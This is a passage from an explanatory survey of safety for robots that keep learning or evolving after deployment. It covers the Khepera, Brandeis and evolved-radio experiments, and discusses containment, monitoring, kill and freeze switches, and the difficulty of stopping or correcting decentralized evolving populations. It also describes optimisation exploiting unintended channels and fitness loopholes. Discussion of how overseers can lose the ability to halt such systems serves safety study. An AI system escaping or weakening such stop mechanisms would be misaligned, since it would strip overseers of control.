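# Safety practices for physical robots that keep learning or evolving after deployment

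## What it means for a robot to keep learning or evolving

A robot keeps learning or evolving if its behaviour continues to change after it starts work, without a person rewriting its program. For most robots, engineers write or train the control program in advance, test it and then leave it alone. In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) describe this as the norm even for advanced humanoid robots.

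The exceptions come from two research traditions. In evolutionary robotics, a computer (or the robots themselves) copies and alters control programs and keeps the ones that perform well, in rough imitation of natural selection. In robot learning, an algorithm adjusts a single control program based on what happened when a robot used it. Either way, the robot in use may differ from the one its makers tested. European machinery law uses the term "self-evolving behaviour" for what such machines do.

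### One small robot, two ways to change it

*Evolutionary robotics* (Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues, 2015) explains artificial evolution using the e-puck, a small wheeled robot. The robot's *controller*, which papers on robot learning usually call a policy, is the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Here the controller is a neural network, a set of simple connected units whose behaviour depends on the strengths of their connections. The *genome* is the stored list of numbers that specifies those strengths. In other experiments, it also specifies the robot's body.

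Suppose the e-puck has to find its way out of a maze. Evolution starts from a batch of genomes, usually random ones. For each genome, the computer builds the corresponding controller, lets it drive the robot through the maze, and calculates a score, such as how close to the exit the robot ended up. The rule for calculating the score is called the *fitness function*. The computer then picks genomes with good scores as parents (*selection*) and copies them with small random changes (*mutation*), often mixing the numbers of two parents. The new batch goes through the same trial, and the cycle repeats until some genome is good enough or the maximum number of trials is reached. Selection depends only on the score, so if the fitness function measures only distance to the exit, a controller that scrapes along the walls can do as well as one that steers cleanly.

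*Reinforcement learning* works on a single controller instead of a population. The robot tries actions and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome, say 1 for leaving the maze and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then adjusts the controller's connection strengths so that actions that led to reward become more likely. On a physical robot, a person, a hand-written check or a learned success detector must judge every attempt to supply the reward (Luo, Bai and colleagues, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, 2026). If the judge misses a kind of damage, training can reinforce the behaviour that caused it. Learning can be quick. In *FastRLAP* (2023), a small wheeled car came close to human driving performance on two courses after 30 minutes of real-world practice without human intervention.

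Evolution usually needs far more trials than a physical robot can survive, so researchers often run it in simulation and copy the best controller to the robot, where it often fails. This difference between a controller's performance in simulation and on a physical robot is called the *reality gap*, and researchers have documented it in tasks as simple as obstacle avoidance. No simulator is exact, and an evolutionary search tends to exploit the simulator's errors because doing so scores as well as a real skill. Adding noise to the simulation helps, as does running some trials on the physical robot. Running every trial on the physical robot removes the gap, but Doncieux and colleagues put the realistic limit at a few hundred trials on one robot, because trials can't run faster than real time and the hardware eventually breaks.

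Another workaround is to let the controller keep developing where the robot works, which is a major reason for allowing change after deployment. But any such search produces many bad controllers, and these now control a real robot in its workplace.

### Four arrangements

The word "learning" covers arrangements that differ a good deal in what a safety engineer would have to watch.

| Arrangement | What changes | Where the change is computed | How soon it affects behaviour |
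|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, then frozen | Nothing while the robot works | On the developer's computers, before deployment | When people install a new version |
| On-robot learning | The controller of one robot | On the robot's own computer or a server linked to it | Within the same working session |
| Fleet learning | One controller that many robots share | On a central server, usually in the cloud | Seconds to hours, once each robot has fetched the update |
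| Evolution of bodies | The bodies of later robots, usually with their controllers | In an evolutionary program, or among the robots themselves | When the next robot has been built |

The computing for on-robot learning can happen inside the robot or on a server. In *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a two-armed robot learned to fold towels and insert screwdriver bits while a human operator stood ready to take over. A server received a record of each attempt, a learning program used it to update the controller, and a new version became available after every five attempts the operator confirmed as successful. The robot switched versions only between attempts, and a whole session took less than an hour. *Incremental Residual Reinforcement Learning Toward Real-World Learning for Social Navigation* (2026) instead runs the entire learning process on the robot's own small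 computer, because a connection to a remote server adds delays and can drop.

Robots also differ in who or what starts the learning. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, gave a model vehicle a learned predictor of what its sensors should report next. When the predictions are badly wrong, the vehicle's software treats the errors as a sign that something has changed and starts retraining automatically.

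In fleet learning, many robots send their experience to one place and get the same controller back. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 two-armed robots this way, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports fleets of up to 96. In *SOP* (2026), a cloud server trains the shared controller continuously, and robots typically fetch the latest version within seconds or tens of seconds. An error that would stay on one machine with on-robot learning can therefore reach every robot that shares the controller.

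Nguyen and colleagues describe a learning robot as two nested loops. In the fast loop, which lasts milliseconds to seconds, the robot acts while its software stays fixed. In the slow loop, which lasts hours to months, updates take effect. The systems described by Gu and colleagues and in *SOP* have already shortened the slow loop to minutes or less. Any check on an update would have to fit within that loop, so shortening it leaves less time for the check.

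### Evolution with nobody in charge

*Embodied evolution* moves the evolutionary cycle out of the laboratory computer and into a group of robots. Ficici, Watson and Pollack coined the phrase in 1999 for their work with eight small robots at Brandeis University. Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2018), in *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, define it by three features:

- **Decentralized.** No central authority chooses the parents or decides which controllers to replace. Each robot does this from the information it has locally.
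- **Online.** Controllers change while the robots go about their tasks, and the process continues after deployment.
- **Parallel.** Two or more robots act and evolve at the same time in the same environment, and they meet often enough to exchange genomes.

Their review also gives a generic control loop that every robot runs for itself. Imagine several e-pucks collecting tokens in a pen. Each starts with a genome, usually random, and the resulting controller drives the wheels in the ordinary way: read the sensors, act, read again. Meanwhile the robot keeps its own score, perhaps the number of tokens collected. When another robot comes within communication range, the two exchange genomes, often with their scores attached, and each stores what it has received. (The literature calls this mating.)

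When a trigger fires, for instance because a fixed time has passed or a "virtual energy" counter has reached zero, the robot selects one or more parents from its store, usually by score. It mutates or mixes them and lets the offspring control its wheels. After initialization, this loop is written to repeat forever.

Some steps can merge. For example, robots may broadcast their genomes continuously, so they only have to come within range of each other to mate. However the loop is implemented, nobody returns the robot to a starting position between controllers, and no outside program oversees the process. A new controller may therefore begin its trial wedged in a corner and get a misleadingly low score, and there is no central log or single place to halt the process unless someone adds them.

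The fitness function alone does not tell a reader what a population of robots is evolving towards. A controller that happens to bring its robot into contact with many others spreads its genome widely, whether or not the designer meant to reward meetings. Bredeche and colleagues stress that the environment exerts selection pressure alongside any stated objective, and that the two can conflict.

In all of this, the robots' bodies stay as people built them. Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012), in *Embodied artificial evolution*, call such systems *weakly embodied* because "birth" and "death" happen only to programs on the robots' processors. In a *strongly embodied* system, the bodies evolve too, so reproduction makes a new physical object and selection removes one. (The term "embodied evolution" was already in use for the weak kind.) The distinction matters a lot for safety because a weakly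 embodied population can develop unsafe behavior, but it cannot add robots or make their bodies stronger. Strong embodiment removes both limits, at least in principle. In 2012 it was mostly a proposal. Robots could assemble copies of themselves from a stock of ready-made modules, but no robot could reproduce the motors and microelectronics inside those modules.

### Why a passed test stops counting

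Suppose a tester establishes that an e-puck always stops before the edge of a table. The result applies only to the controller, speed, sensors and surface tested. If learning later makes the robot faster, the existing test certificate is no longer true. *Physical AI* (2026) states more generally that safety claims apply to specific controllers, bodies and operating conditions, and that adaptation can invalidate them even when it improves performance.

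Luo and colleagues note that an updated controller may also break the assumptions of a safeguard that engineers designed for the old one. In one system they discuss, an update changes the scale that links the controller's output numbers to motor commands, so engineers would need to recheck a limit written in the old scale. Nguyen and colleagues describe the problem of forgetting, in which an update may raise average performance while erasing a rarely used reaction that matters for safety. They know of no humanoid system that explicitly protects such reactions.

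Reverting to an earlier version restores the robot's software but does not repair a crushed object or a damaged gripper. The old controller may also be incompatible with other components that have changed since.

Learning after deployment complicates certification. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says that approval based on a single snapshot before deployment is poorly suited to systems that change afterwards, and *ARC* (2026) notes that a robot assessed on day 0 may be substantively different by day 90. The 90-day figure is only illustrative. Much of this literature reasons from how the systems work, and Luo and colleagues say that their own requirements for rechecking safety across successive versions have not yet been tested on a physical system that revises itself.

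A robot with a frozen controller can still become unsafe, because its body and surroundings keep changing. Nguyen and colleagues list worn hardware, drifting sensors, new objects and new users among the changes that a robot meets over years of service. A braking distance learned on fresh tyres is wrong on worn ones. If the software's model of the robot's body is out of date, every safety check that relies on the model inherits the error. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists online adaptation alongside a replaced sensor, a recalibration and a rearranged workspace as changes that can invalidate a safety claim without an obvious failure. Switching learning off therefore does not return a robot to the condition in which it passed its test, and it can also stop the robot from compensating for wear.

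### Containment, monitoring and stopping

*Containment* means limits on where a robot that keeps learning or evolving can go, what it can do, what it can change in itself and whether it can reproduce. Examples include a wall, a *fixed routine* (a behaviour that people program and learning cannot alter) and a *safety filter* (a fixed program that checks each command from the learning controller and changes those that would break a stated limit).

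*Monitoring* means recording and checking both the robot's behaviour and the changes to its controller. A camera over the pen records only the behaviour. Bredeche and colleagues doubt that users can monitor either closely, and think it may be impossible in the situations where autonomous robots would be most useful.

Cutting power to a robot's motors stops its movement but may leave a learned fault in memory, so the fault could return when the robot restarts. Eiben and colleagues wanted two separate devices, a kill switch to shut down an evolving system and a freeze switch to end its evolution while the robots keep working.

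Much of what contained these robots was there for some other reason, so the answers need careful reading. In the evolution experiments of the 1990s, a robot drove around an arena while connected to an external computer and tracked by an external device. Doncieux and colleagues present this as a way to measure fitness without a simulator, but the setup also kept the robot in one place and under observation. *SOP* applies updates only between attempts, and the stated purpose is to keep a mid-attempt change from corrupting the training records. The operators in *Learning from Fleet Experience* are there to label outcomes and reset the scene.

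Such arrangements may well have prevented harm, but the researchers did not test them as safety measures, and a measure that exists for convenience can disappear when it stops being convenient. For example, once learning can run on the robot's own processor, engineers have good practical reasons to remove the external computer, which also removes a place from which someone could have inspected or paused the learning.

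## Single machines evolved on hardware: the Khepera robot and an evolved radio

Most early work on evolving robot controllers took place in simulation. Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, instead ran every trial on one physical robot. The robot, Khepera, was a 70 g disc, 55 mm across, that moved on two wheels. It had eight infrared sensors, six on one side and two on the other, which detected objects within about 4 or 5 cm.

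The population of 80 genomes existed only as numbers on a workstation. A single Khepera robot tested the corresponding controllers one after another, so each generation consisted of 80 short drives.

### The looping maze

Khepera drove around a closed loop of corridor, about 80 by 50 cm on the outside, with passages 8 to 12 cm wide. Each controller was a small neural network that connected the sensors to the motors, and its genome listed 20 connection strengths and similar values. Each controller ran for 80 actions of 300 milliseconds, or 24 seconds. The computer then sent random speeds to the wheels for five seconds so that the next controller would not start where the last one had got stuck. A generation took about 39 minutes and 100 generations about 65 hours, without human intervention.

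The fitness function gave each action a score:

Φ = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

V is the average speed of the two wheels, Δv is the difference between their speeds (taking direction into account), and i is the reading of the most strongly activated sensor. All three run from 0 to 1. The computer averaged Φ over the whole trial. Because the terms multiply, a controller that does very badly on one of them earns almost nothing, however well it does on the others. The values below are illustrative:

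| Behaviour | V | Δv | i | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spins on the spot at full speed, away from walls | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Drives fast and straight, hugging a wall | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| Drives at moderate speed, steers gently, keeps its distance | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.29 |

The best evolved controllers scored about 0.3. A perfect score required driving straight at full speed in open space, which was impossible in the maze.

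Floreano, in *Reducing Human Design and Increasing Adaptability in Evolutionary Robotics*, explains what would happen without each term. If speed did not count, a robot parked away from the walls would get the maximum score. If straightness did not count, a robot spinning fast would get it. If the sensor reading did not count, evolution would produce robots that drove at full speed until they crashed. Even the complete formula gives fairly high scores to some robots that drive badly. A robot spinning at half speed in open space (V and Δv both 0.5) would score about 0.15, half as much as the best controllers.

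Most controllers in the first generations spun on the spot, while the best crept forward at about 2 mm/s. By the 50th generation, the best drove complete laps without touching the walls. They drove with the six-sensor side in front, although the formula favored neither direction. Robots that drove the other way got stuck in corners they could not sense, and their genomes soon disappeared.

The best controllers also never exceeded 48 mm/s, although the motors could reach 80 mm/s. The sensors updated only every 300 milliseconds, so at full speed the robot would have covered 24 mm between readings. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) reports that the robots often collided when researchers made them go faster.

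Khepera's safe speed limit was a learned habit that no fixed routine enforced, so further evolution in a wider corridor or with a different fitness function could have removed it. The controllers coped with new lighting, unfamiliar objects and other Kheperas, but they did not transfer to the Koala, a larger six-wheeled robot with a different sensor layout. *Evolutionary Neurocontrollers for Autonomous Mobile Robots* reports that recovering the earlier scores on the Koala took about 30 more generations.

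### Homing without a reward for homing

Two years after the maze paper, Floreano and Mondada's *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* dropped the straightness term and gave Khepera a battery to manage. The new arena measured 40 by 45 cm. A black patch in one corner represented a charger, and a small tower of lamps above it provided the only light.

The battery was simulated. It ran down after 50 actions, about 20 seconds, and refilled as soon as the robot crossed the patch. A controller's trial ended when the battery ran out, or after 150 actions at the latest. The experiment took ten days, and the researchers estimated that it would have taken about six years with Khepera's real battery.

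The score for each action was now V × (1 − i), except on the charging patch, where the robot scored nothing. The computer divided the total by 150 however long the robot had lasted, which made recharging worthwhile. A robot spinning at full speed in the middle of the arena could score nearly 1 per action, but its battery would die after 50 actions, leaving it with a final score of about 50/150, or 0.33. A robot that recharged in time could keep scoring for all 150 actions.

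After 240 generations of 100 controllers, the best one toured the arena, returned to the charging patch with about a tenth of its charge and less than two seconds left, then turned round and drove out again. The fitness function had no term for recharging, but the researchers had arranged the arena so that recharging would be an advantage, and they wanted to see whether the behaviour would appear.

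During evolution the lamps and the charger had always been in the same place, so a robot that headed for the light scored as well as one that headed for the charger. When the researchers moved the lamps to another corner and left the charger where it was, the robot drove to the lamps and circled there until its battery ran out. After about 20 more generations, the population had adapted to the new arrangement. Obstacles were a bigger problem. After almost 1,000 hours of evolution in an arena with obstacles, the best robots could reach the charger from only a few starting positions.

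### What contained Khepera, and what stopped it

Neither of the two original papers discusses danger to people, and with this robot there was hardly any. At top speed, Khepera carried about as much energy as it would gain by falling a third of a millimetre. Its low mass and weak motors were the main limits on harm, and evolution could not change them. Floreano and Mondada valued the small size because it protected the robot. In their later review, they write that a 50 mm robot survives hitting a wall at 50 mm/s, while a 1 m robot hitting it at 1 m/s would probably be seriously damaged. Early controllers crash the robot constantly, and Khepera ran this way for weeks.

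The walls kept the robot in, but they were there as the obstacles it had to learn to avoid.

A cable connected Khepera to the workstation through rotating contacts that kept the cable from twisting. The cable supplied power and carried sensor readings to the workstation and motor commands to the robot. The neural network and the evolutionary program both ran on the workstation, and the robot's own processor handled only the sensors and motors. The researchers chose this arrangement because they wanted the workstation's storage and analysis software, and a power supply that would last through long runs. They noted that the software could be made to fit on the robot, so the arrangement was optional.

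The workstation recorded every controller and its trial, and Floreano, Mondada and colleagues compare this archive to a fossil record in *Evolution of Embodied Intelligence*. The researchers did little in-person supervision. In the maze experiment, the workstation was a few rooms away from the robot. During the ten-day homing run, they followed progress on screen and went in now and then to replace blown bulbs, without pausing evolution. They used a laser system to track the robot's exact position only afterwards, when they studied finished controllers.

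Individual trials ended automatically. The homing experiment limited each trial to 150 actions so that the next controller would be tested even if the robot kept recharging. The researchers ended the full run while scores were still rising. Neither paper describes an emergency stop.

Stopping evolution was easy because one computer held every genome and chose every parent, which is not true when robots exchange genomes among themselves. Stopping the robot may have been harder. Unplugging the cable would have disconnected it from its controller, but Khepera also had batteries that lasted 30 to 40 minutes, and Floreano and Mondada do not report what the motors did when commands stopped arriving.

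### The evolved radio

In the Khepera experiments, evolution could change only the numbers in a program. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes experiments in which evolution changed the wiring of a physical circuit. Layzell had built a board with a grid of electronic switches that could connect plug-in components in many ways. Each genome specified which switches to close. A computer set the switches, then measured and scored the circuit's output.

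The aim was to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, from ten transistors. The target frequency was 25,000 cycles per second (25 kHz), and the circuit could not include the capacitors engineers normally use to set the timing.

Randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so a fitness function that rewarded only oscillation would have given evolution nothing to start from. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was just noise. Circuits with a frequency above 60 Hz scored higher the closer they were to the target frequency and the steadier they stayed across 20 samples taken over 2 milliseconds. The 60 Hz threshold kept the measuring equipment from mistaking the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply for oscillation.

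Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope, which displays how a voltage changes over time, showed that their signals were weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs instead of oscillating. The radio signals stayed steady long enough to score well in a 2-millisecond test. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial.

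A radio of this kind needs an input that responds to extremely faint signals. The researchers found signs of such an input. The output voltage rose when they held a hand near the circuits and fell again if the person was earthed. The researchers do not report shielding the circuits or switching off the PCs, either of which would have tested the explanation more directly.

Other circuits on the board depended on equipment that was not meant to be part of them. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Some circuits worked only while the oscilloscope was connected, because it gave current a path to ground. That dependence complicates monitoring an evolving system, because the measuring instrument was part of what made the circuit work.

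Adrian Thompson evolved a chip to tell two tones apart, with similar results. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on quirks of that particular chip. Its performance got worse when Thompson disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit. The paper collects anecdotes that researchers submitted because they were surprising, so it shows that such results occur but not how often.

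### How far the circuit result applies to robots

Bird and Layzell argue that new sensors can evolve in a device that operates in the physical world if its parts have no fixed function and respond to many kinds of physical influence. Khepera operated in the physical world, but its parts had fixed functions. Its sensors fed a network whose layout never changed, and mutation altered only the numbers in that network, so Khepera could not have evolved to use its circuit board as an aerial, however many generations were run. The same limit applies to any robot whose evolution or learning is confined to software, unless that software can also change how the hardware is configured.

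Such a robot can still use its sensors in unexpected ways, as the homing robot did with the lamps. Floreano, Mondada and colleagues describe another case, in which researchers at the University of Sussex evolved controllers for a camera that moved on an overhead frame and had to approach a rectangle and avoid a triangle. The evolved controllers used only two small patches of the image as the camera swept sideways. They treated the shape as a triangle if both patches responded at once and as a rectangle if the upper one responded first. This worked for the two shapes in the experiment, but the controllers would presumably have treated any other shape that triggered the upper patch first as a rectangle too.

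None of these systems got around a safety limit, and the unintended solutions did no reported harm. They support a narrower point about testing: a good score does not show that the intended behaviour has evolved. Evolution on hardware can use any physical channel that affects the score, even one the researchers do not know about. Researchers found the homing robot's dependence on the lamps and the radio circuits' dependence on outside signals by changing the surroundings or taking a measurement not used in selection, because neither dependence could be detected from the score.

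## Eight robots that evolved in a pen at Brandeis University

A single workstation controlled Khepera's evolution. In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) instead had eight robots score themselves and pass genes directly to one another as they drove around. This was the first working example of embodied evolution.

Watson and colleagues used a population of robots partly to save time. Maja Mataric and Dave Cliff, two critics of evolutionary robotics, had calculated that a run with 15-second trials could take about five years on a single robot. Watson and colleagues replied that 100 robots working in parallel would need 18 days. They also wanted to see whether a population of robots could evolve without a central program controlling it.

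### The robots and their task

Each robot was 12 cm across and had a plastic food container for a body, two Lego motors, two light sensors and a small microcontroller. The pen measured 130 by 200 cm, with a lamp in the middle. Each robot had to reach the lamp repeatedly from anywhere in the pen.

The controller was a very small neural network with two inputs. One input, s, was 1 if the left light sensor was receiving more light than the right, and 0 otherwise. The other was always 1. Both inputs fed both motors, which made four connections, each with a whole-number weight from −8 to 7. The genome consisted of these four weights, here called a, b, c and d:

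left motor = a + b × s

right motor = c + d × s

A controller therefore had only two pairs of motor speeds, one for each value of s. For example, if the weights were a = 6, b = −3, c = 3 and d = 3, the motors would run at 6 and 3 when the light was on the right, and the robot would curve right. When the light was on the left, they would run at 3 and 6, and the robot would curve left. Each weight had 16 possible values, so there were 16⁴ = 65,536 possible controllers.

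All the weights started at zero, so the motors did not move. The researchers put the robots in a tight cluster at one end of the pen so they would be close enough to exchange genes.

### How a gene moved between robots

Watson and colleagues called their method the *Probabilistic Gene Transfer Algorithm*. Each robot kept an "energy" level between 10 and 255, which reflected how often it had been reaching the lamp and had nothing to do with its battery. Every robot ran the same program in a loop:

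1. **Do the task.** The robot reads its sensors and sets its motors. If it has reached the lamp, its energy rises by 127, up to the maximum of 255.
2. **Perhaps send a gene.** The robot draws a random number up to 255. If its energy is higher than that number, it picks one of its four weights at random, adds 0, 1 or −1, and broadcasts the result by infrared. Its own weight stays the same, and its energy falls by 1.
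3. **Perhaps accept a gene.** If a gene has arrived from another robot, the robot draws another random number. If its energy is lower than that number, the new value overwrites its own.

Suppose a robot with energy 200 meets one with energy 50, and the infrared signal gets through. On each pass through the loop, the chances are roughly as follows:

| Direction | Sender broadcasts | Receiver accepts | Gene crosses |
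|---|---|---|---|
| From 200 to 50 | 200/255 ≈ 0.78 | 205/255 ≈ 0.80 | ≈ 0.63 |
| From 50 to 200 | 50/255 ≈ 0.20 | 55/255 ≈ 0.22 | ≈ 0.04 |

A gene is about 15 times more likely to pass from the successful robot to the unsuccessful one than the other way. If the successful robot's third weight is 4 and the mutation adds 1, the unsuccessful robot's third weight becomes 5 and its other three weights don't change. The successful robot's energy drops to 199, and the unsuccessful robot's stays at 50.

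Two visits to the lamp raised a robot's energy from the minimum to the maximum. Energy could not fall below 10, so even a robot that never reached the lamp kept broadcasting on about 4% of passes.

A robot's energy did not reset when it accepted a new gene, so the level partly reflected controllers the robot no longer ran. Watson and colleagues accepted this because a new controller usually resembles the old one, and carrying the energy over shortens the evaluation. But a robot with high energy that accepts a bad gene keeps spreading it as if it were a good one. Without further visits to the lamp, its energy would take 100 broadcasts to fall from 200 to 100.

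### What evolved

The researchers ran evolution six times, for 140 minutes each. For comparison, they did six runs with the best weights they could find by hand and two with random weights, all without evolution. Within 20 minutes, the evolving robots together averaged four visits to the lamp per minute, or one visit per robot every two minutes. They eventually outperformed the hand-designed controller.

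The evidence that evolution did better than hand design falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Watson and colleagues report that a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares two sets of results by their rank order, "indicates that EE outperforms the designed solution with probability p = 0.935". They use p here as a level of confidence. A p-value is ordinarily the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, so smaller values are stronger evidence. The conventional value would be about 1 − 0.935 = 0.065, slightly above the 0.05 threshold. The experiment shows clearly that decentralized evolution can find good controllers, but only suggests that they were better than the hand-designed one.

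The hand-designed robot weaved towards the lamp, curving left or right depending on which side was brighter. Many evolved populations converged on looping instead, with the robot always turning the same way and varying how tightly it curved. Some robots backed up in short arcs to correct their heading, and a few approached the lamp entirely in reverse.

Robots that looped could drive faster than robots that weaved, although looping looks inefficient. The robots did not read their light sensors very often, so a weaving robot that drove too fast overshot before it detected that the light had changed sides, and the researchers had to run it below top speed. In 2002, Watson and colleagues proposed this and several other hypotheses to explain the looping, and said the cause might simply be their choice of settings. Lehman and colleagues later reported some of these hypotheses as results of analysis,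 writing that looping controllers make up a very large share of the possible genomes, cope better with differences between individual robots, and get stuck in corners less often.

The robots earned energy only for reaching the lamp, so reaching it in reverse earned as much as reaching it any other way. This was harmless for a food container on wheels, but a heavier machine with obstacle sensors only at the front would be unable to detect obstacles in its path while reversing.

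### What evolution could not reach

Watson and colleagues do not describe any of the robots' limits as safety measures, but several restricted what could happen. The walls kept the robots in the pen, and Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the population's size and membership were fixed.

There were also only 65,536 possible controllers. At one minute per controller, eight robots could have tried them all in under six days, so a tester could in principle have observed every controller that evolution might produce. Nobody can do that with the far larger networks used in robot learning today.

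The infrared signal carried only about 4 cm from the edge of one robot to the edge of another. New weights came only from other robots, and mutation affected only the broadcast copy, so a robot out of range of all the others could not change. Watson and colleagues count isolation as a weakness of their method because it can halt evolution, but it would have been useful to someone who wanted evolution to stop. Moving a robot to its own pen would have frozen its controller, and the robot could still have done its job because the evolved robots also worked well alone. This is an inference from the algorithm, as the researchers did not separate robots to stop evolution.

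Two fixed routines operated independently of the evolving network:

- **Reset at the lamp.** An infrared beacon above the lamp signalled that a robot had arrived. The robot then drove to a random position at the edge of the pen and started again.
- **Escape when stuck.** If a robot's sensor readings stayed the same for some time, the program assumed that it was stuck against a wall or another robot and turned it by a random amount.

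Both routines were there so that nobody had to reposition the robots by hand. They also illustrate a basic safety arrangement in which a fixed routine temporarily takes over from the evolved controller.

A fixed routine helps only in situations that its trigger detects, however. The escape routine responded to unchanging light readings and not to contact, so it would not have started if a robot pushed another across the floor while the light on its own sensors varied. Evolved controllers could also have come to depend on the routines. A controller that could not get off a wall could still do well, because the escape routine freed it, but it might fail if an engineer later removed the routine as unnecessary.

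### What the desktop computer recorded

When a robot detected the beacon, it replied with its identity number. A desktop computer recorded the number and the time, and the researchers used these records to plot the population's performance. The computer had no part in choosing parents or passing on genes.

The log recorded only successes, so a robot that stalled or spent an hour ramming its neighbours would have shown up only as a gap. Watson and colleagues write that avoiding centralization made monitoring "more awkward" and that their hardware could not track reproduction at all. They therefore had no record of which robots had passed which genes to which others.

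The algorithm made it even harder to trace a bad gene to its source. A robot did not need to track which robots were nearby, how well they were performing, or whether any had received its broadcast. The system could therefore tolerate lost messages, but no robot held the information needed for tracing.

The Brandeis robots could have kept better records without central control if their microcontrollers had had enough memory. Hunt and Hauert (2020), in *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, suggest that each robot in a swarm could keep a short "black box" recording of its sensor readings, messages and actions. Each Brandeis robot could have logged the genes it accepted in the same way.

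### The electrified floor

Strips of stainless steel tape, connected alternately to the positive and negative sides of a power supply, covered the floor of the pen. Each robot had four contacts underneath, spaced so that at least one always touched a positive strip and at least one a negative strip. The floor let the robots run for hours without stopping to recharge and without cables, which would have tangled.

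The floor powered every robot, but each robot also carried a rechargeable cell to cover moments of poor contact. If someone had cut the power to the floor, the robots would presumably have kept driving and exchanging genes until their cells ran down. The floor could have served as a shared off switch only if something also disconnected the cells, or if a fixed routine halted each robot when floor power disappeared. This too is an inference from the design, and Watson and colleagues describe no such arrangement.

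A similar floor at the University of Reading supports this point. In *Museum Robots*, Hutt and Warwick describe exhibits whose robots had backup batteries that charged constantly from the floor. They call this arrangement an uninterruptible power supply. They did take one measure explicitly for safety, keeping the floor well below 50 volts to reduce the risk of shocks.

The Reading robots also had a radio link to a base station, which coordinated the exhibit and let staff swap robots for servicing. In one exhibit, six robots took about two minutes to learn, by reinforcement, to follow each other in a line. The exhibit then stopped them and reset itself for the next visitor. Learning robots on a powered floor can therefore have a central point of control, which the Brandeis researchers left out on purpose.

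### The case for having no centre, and what it costs

Watson and colleagues give two main reasons for leaving out a central coordinator. The first is that a computer coordinating every trial and exchange becomes a bottleneck as robots are added, whereas robots that deal only with their neighbours could in principle number in the hundreds or thousands. (Later researchers did move to collectives of 100 or more, mostly in simulation.) The second is reliability. For robots that have to keep learning somewhere remote, such as Mars, a failure of the coordinator or the link to it would stop all learning. Without a coordinator, losing a few robots only slows the population down.

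*HEAL* (2026) makes the same argument against federated learning, a machine learning method in which many devices train a shared model through a central server. It adds that a single server is an easy target for attackers.

A single point of failure also gives an overseer one place from which to control the system, though. The Brandeis robots had no such point, so halting their evolution would have required someone to reach every robot. That only meant picking up eight small robots in a pen, but it could be impossible with thousands spread over a wide area.

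Correcting evolution is harder than halting it, because one missed robot can spread a harmful gene again. Suppose a researcher finds such a gene and reloads seven of the robots with good weights, but overlooks the eighth, which has an energy of 200. If reloading sets the seven to the minimum energy of 10, each will accept about 96% of the genes that reach it. Each time the eighth robot makes a pass next to a repaired one, the chance that it transfers a gene is about 0.78 × 0.96, or 0.75. Reloading the seven with energy 255 would make them reject almost all genes at first, but this protection would fade as they broadcast.

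The rules would also allow a crude remote stop. The algorithm doesn't check who sent a gene, so a hand-held transmitter that kept broadcasting zeros would push nearby robots back towards the motionless controller they started with, although the escape routine would still turn them now and then. But anyone else with a transmitter could have sent them different weights just as easily.

Decentralized machine learning has the same difficulty with correction. *Unlearning* means removing the effect of particular data or a particular contributor from a trained model. According to *PDLRecover* (2025), unlearning is slow without a central server because every device must exchange updates with the others, and it can fail if some devices are malicious or have dropped out. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) describes research on the problem as still limited.

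One response is to let the robots police each other. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) had robots estimate what share of a floor was white and vote out members whose reports looked wrong. A robot had to leave if it appeared on at least half of the submitted lists of suspects, and newcomers could vote only after contributing enough valid estimates. In one set of simulations, the swarm began with faulty robots that disguised their false reports. Voting kept the faulty share to around a third but also removed some honest robots.

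Such a vote would be hard to combine with evolution. Zakir and colleagues' robots were all supposed to report roughly the same number, so an unusual report was a reason for suspicion. But improvements in an evolving population start as unusual behaviour, so a vote against outliers might have expelled the first robot that looped.

Another response is to separate the shared stop from the rest of the system. In *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) praise decentralized control for having no common point of failure, but insist that people must be able to monitor real-world swarms and intervene if necessary. Hunt and Hauert describe how this might work for 100 imaginary floating robots that monitor pollution in a harbour. An operator sends a stop message, and the robots pass it on through the swarm and gather in one place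 for collection. They still coordinate their ordinary work among themselves. In an evolving population, the code for relaying and obeying the message would have to be a fixed routine, like the reset at the lamp, and each robot would have to be in contact with at least one other.

Zhou and Hunt (2026), in *Facultative Swarming*, propose robots that would follow a central planner in good conditions and coordinate locally when central planning takes too many resources or becomes too risky. They describe centrally planned systems as easier to verify but brittle when communication fails, and decentralized swarms as robust but hard to certify. They have tested the switching in simulation for one case, an overloaded planner, in which the centre can still call the robots back. If the link is lost or an attacker has taken over the centre, the robots have to decide for themselves when to return to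 central control, so the overseer's authority is weakest when something has already gone wrong. For this reason, some later proposals for robots with evolving bodies keep the making of new robots under central control.

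## Robot swarms that evolve with and without a set task

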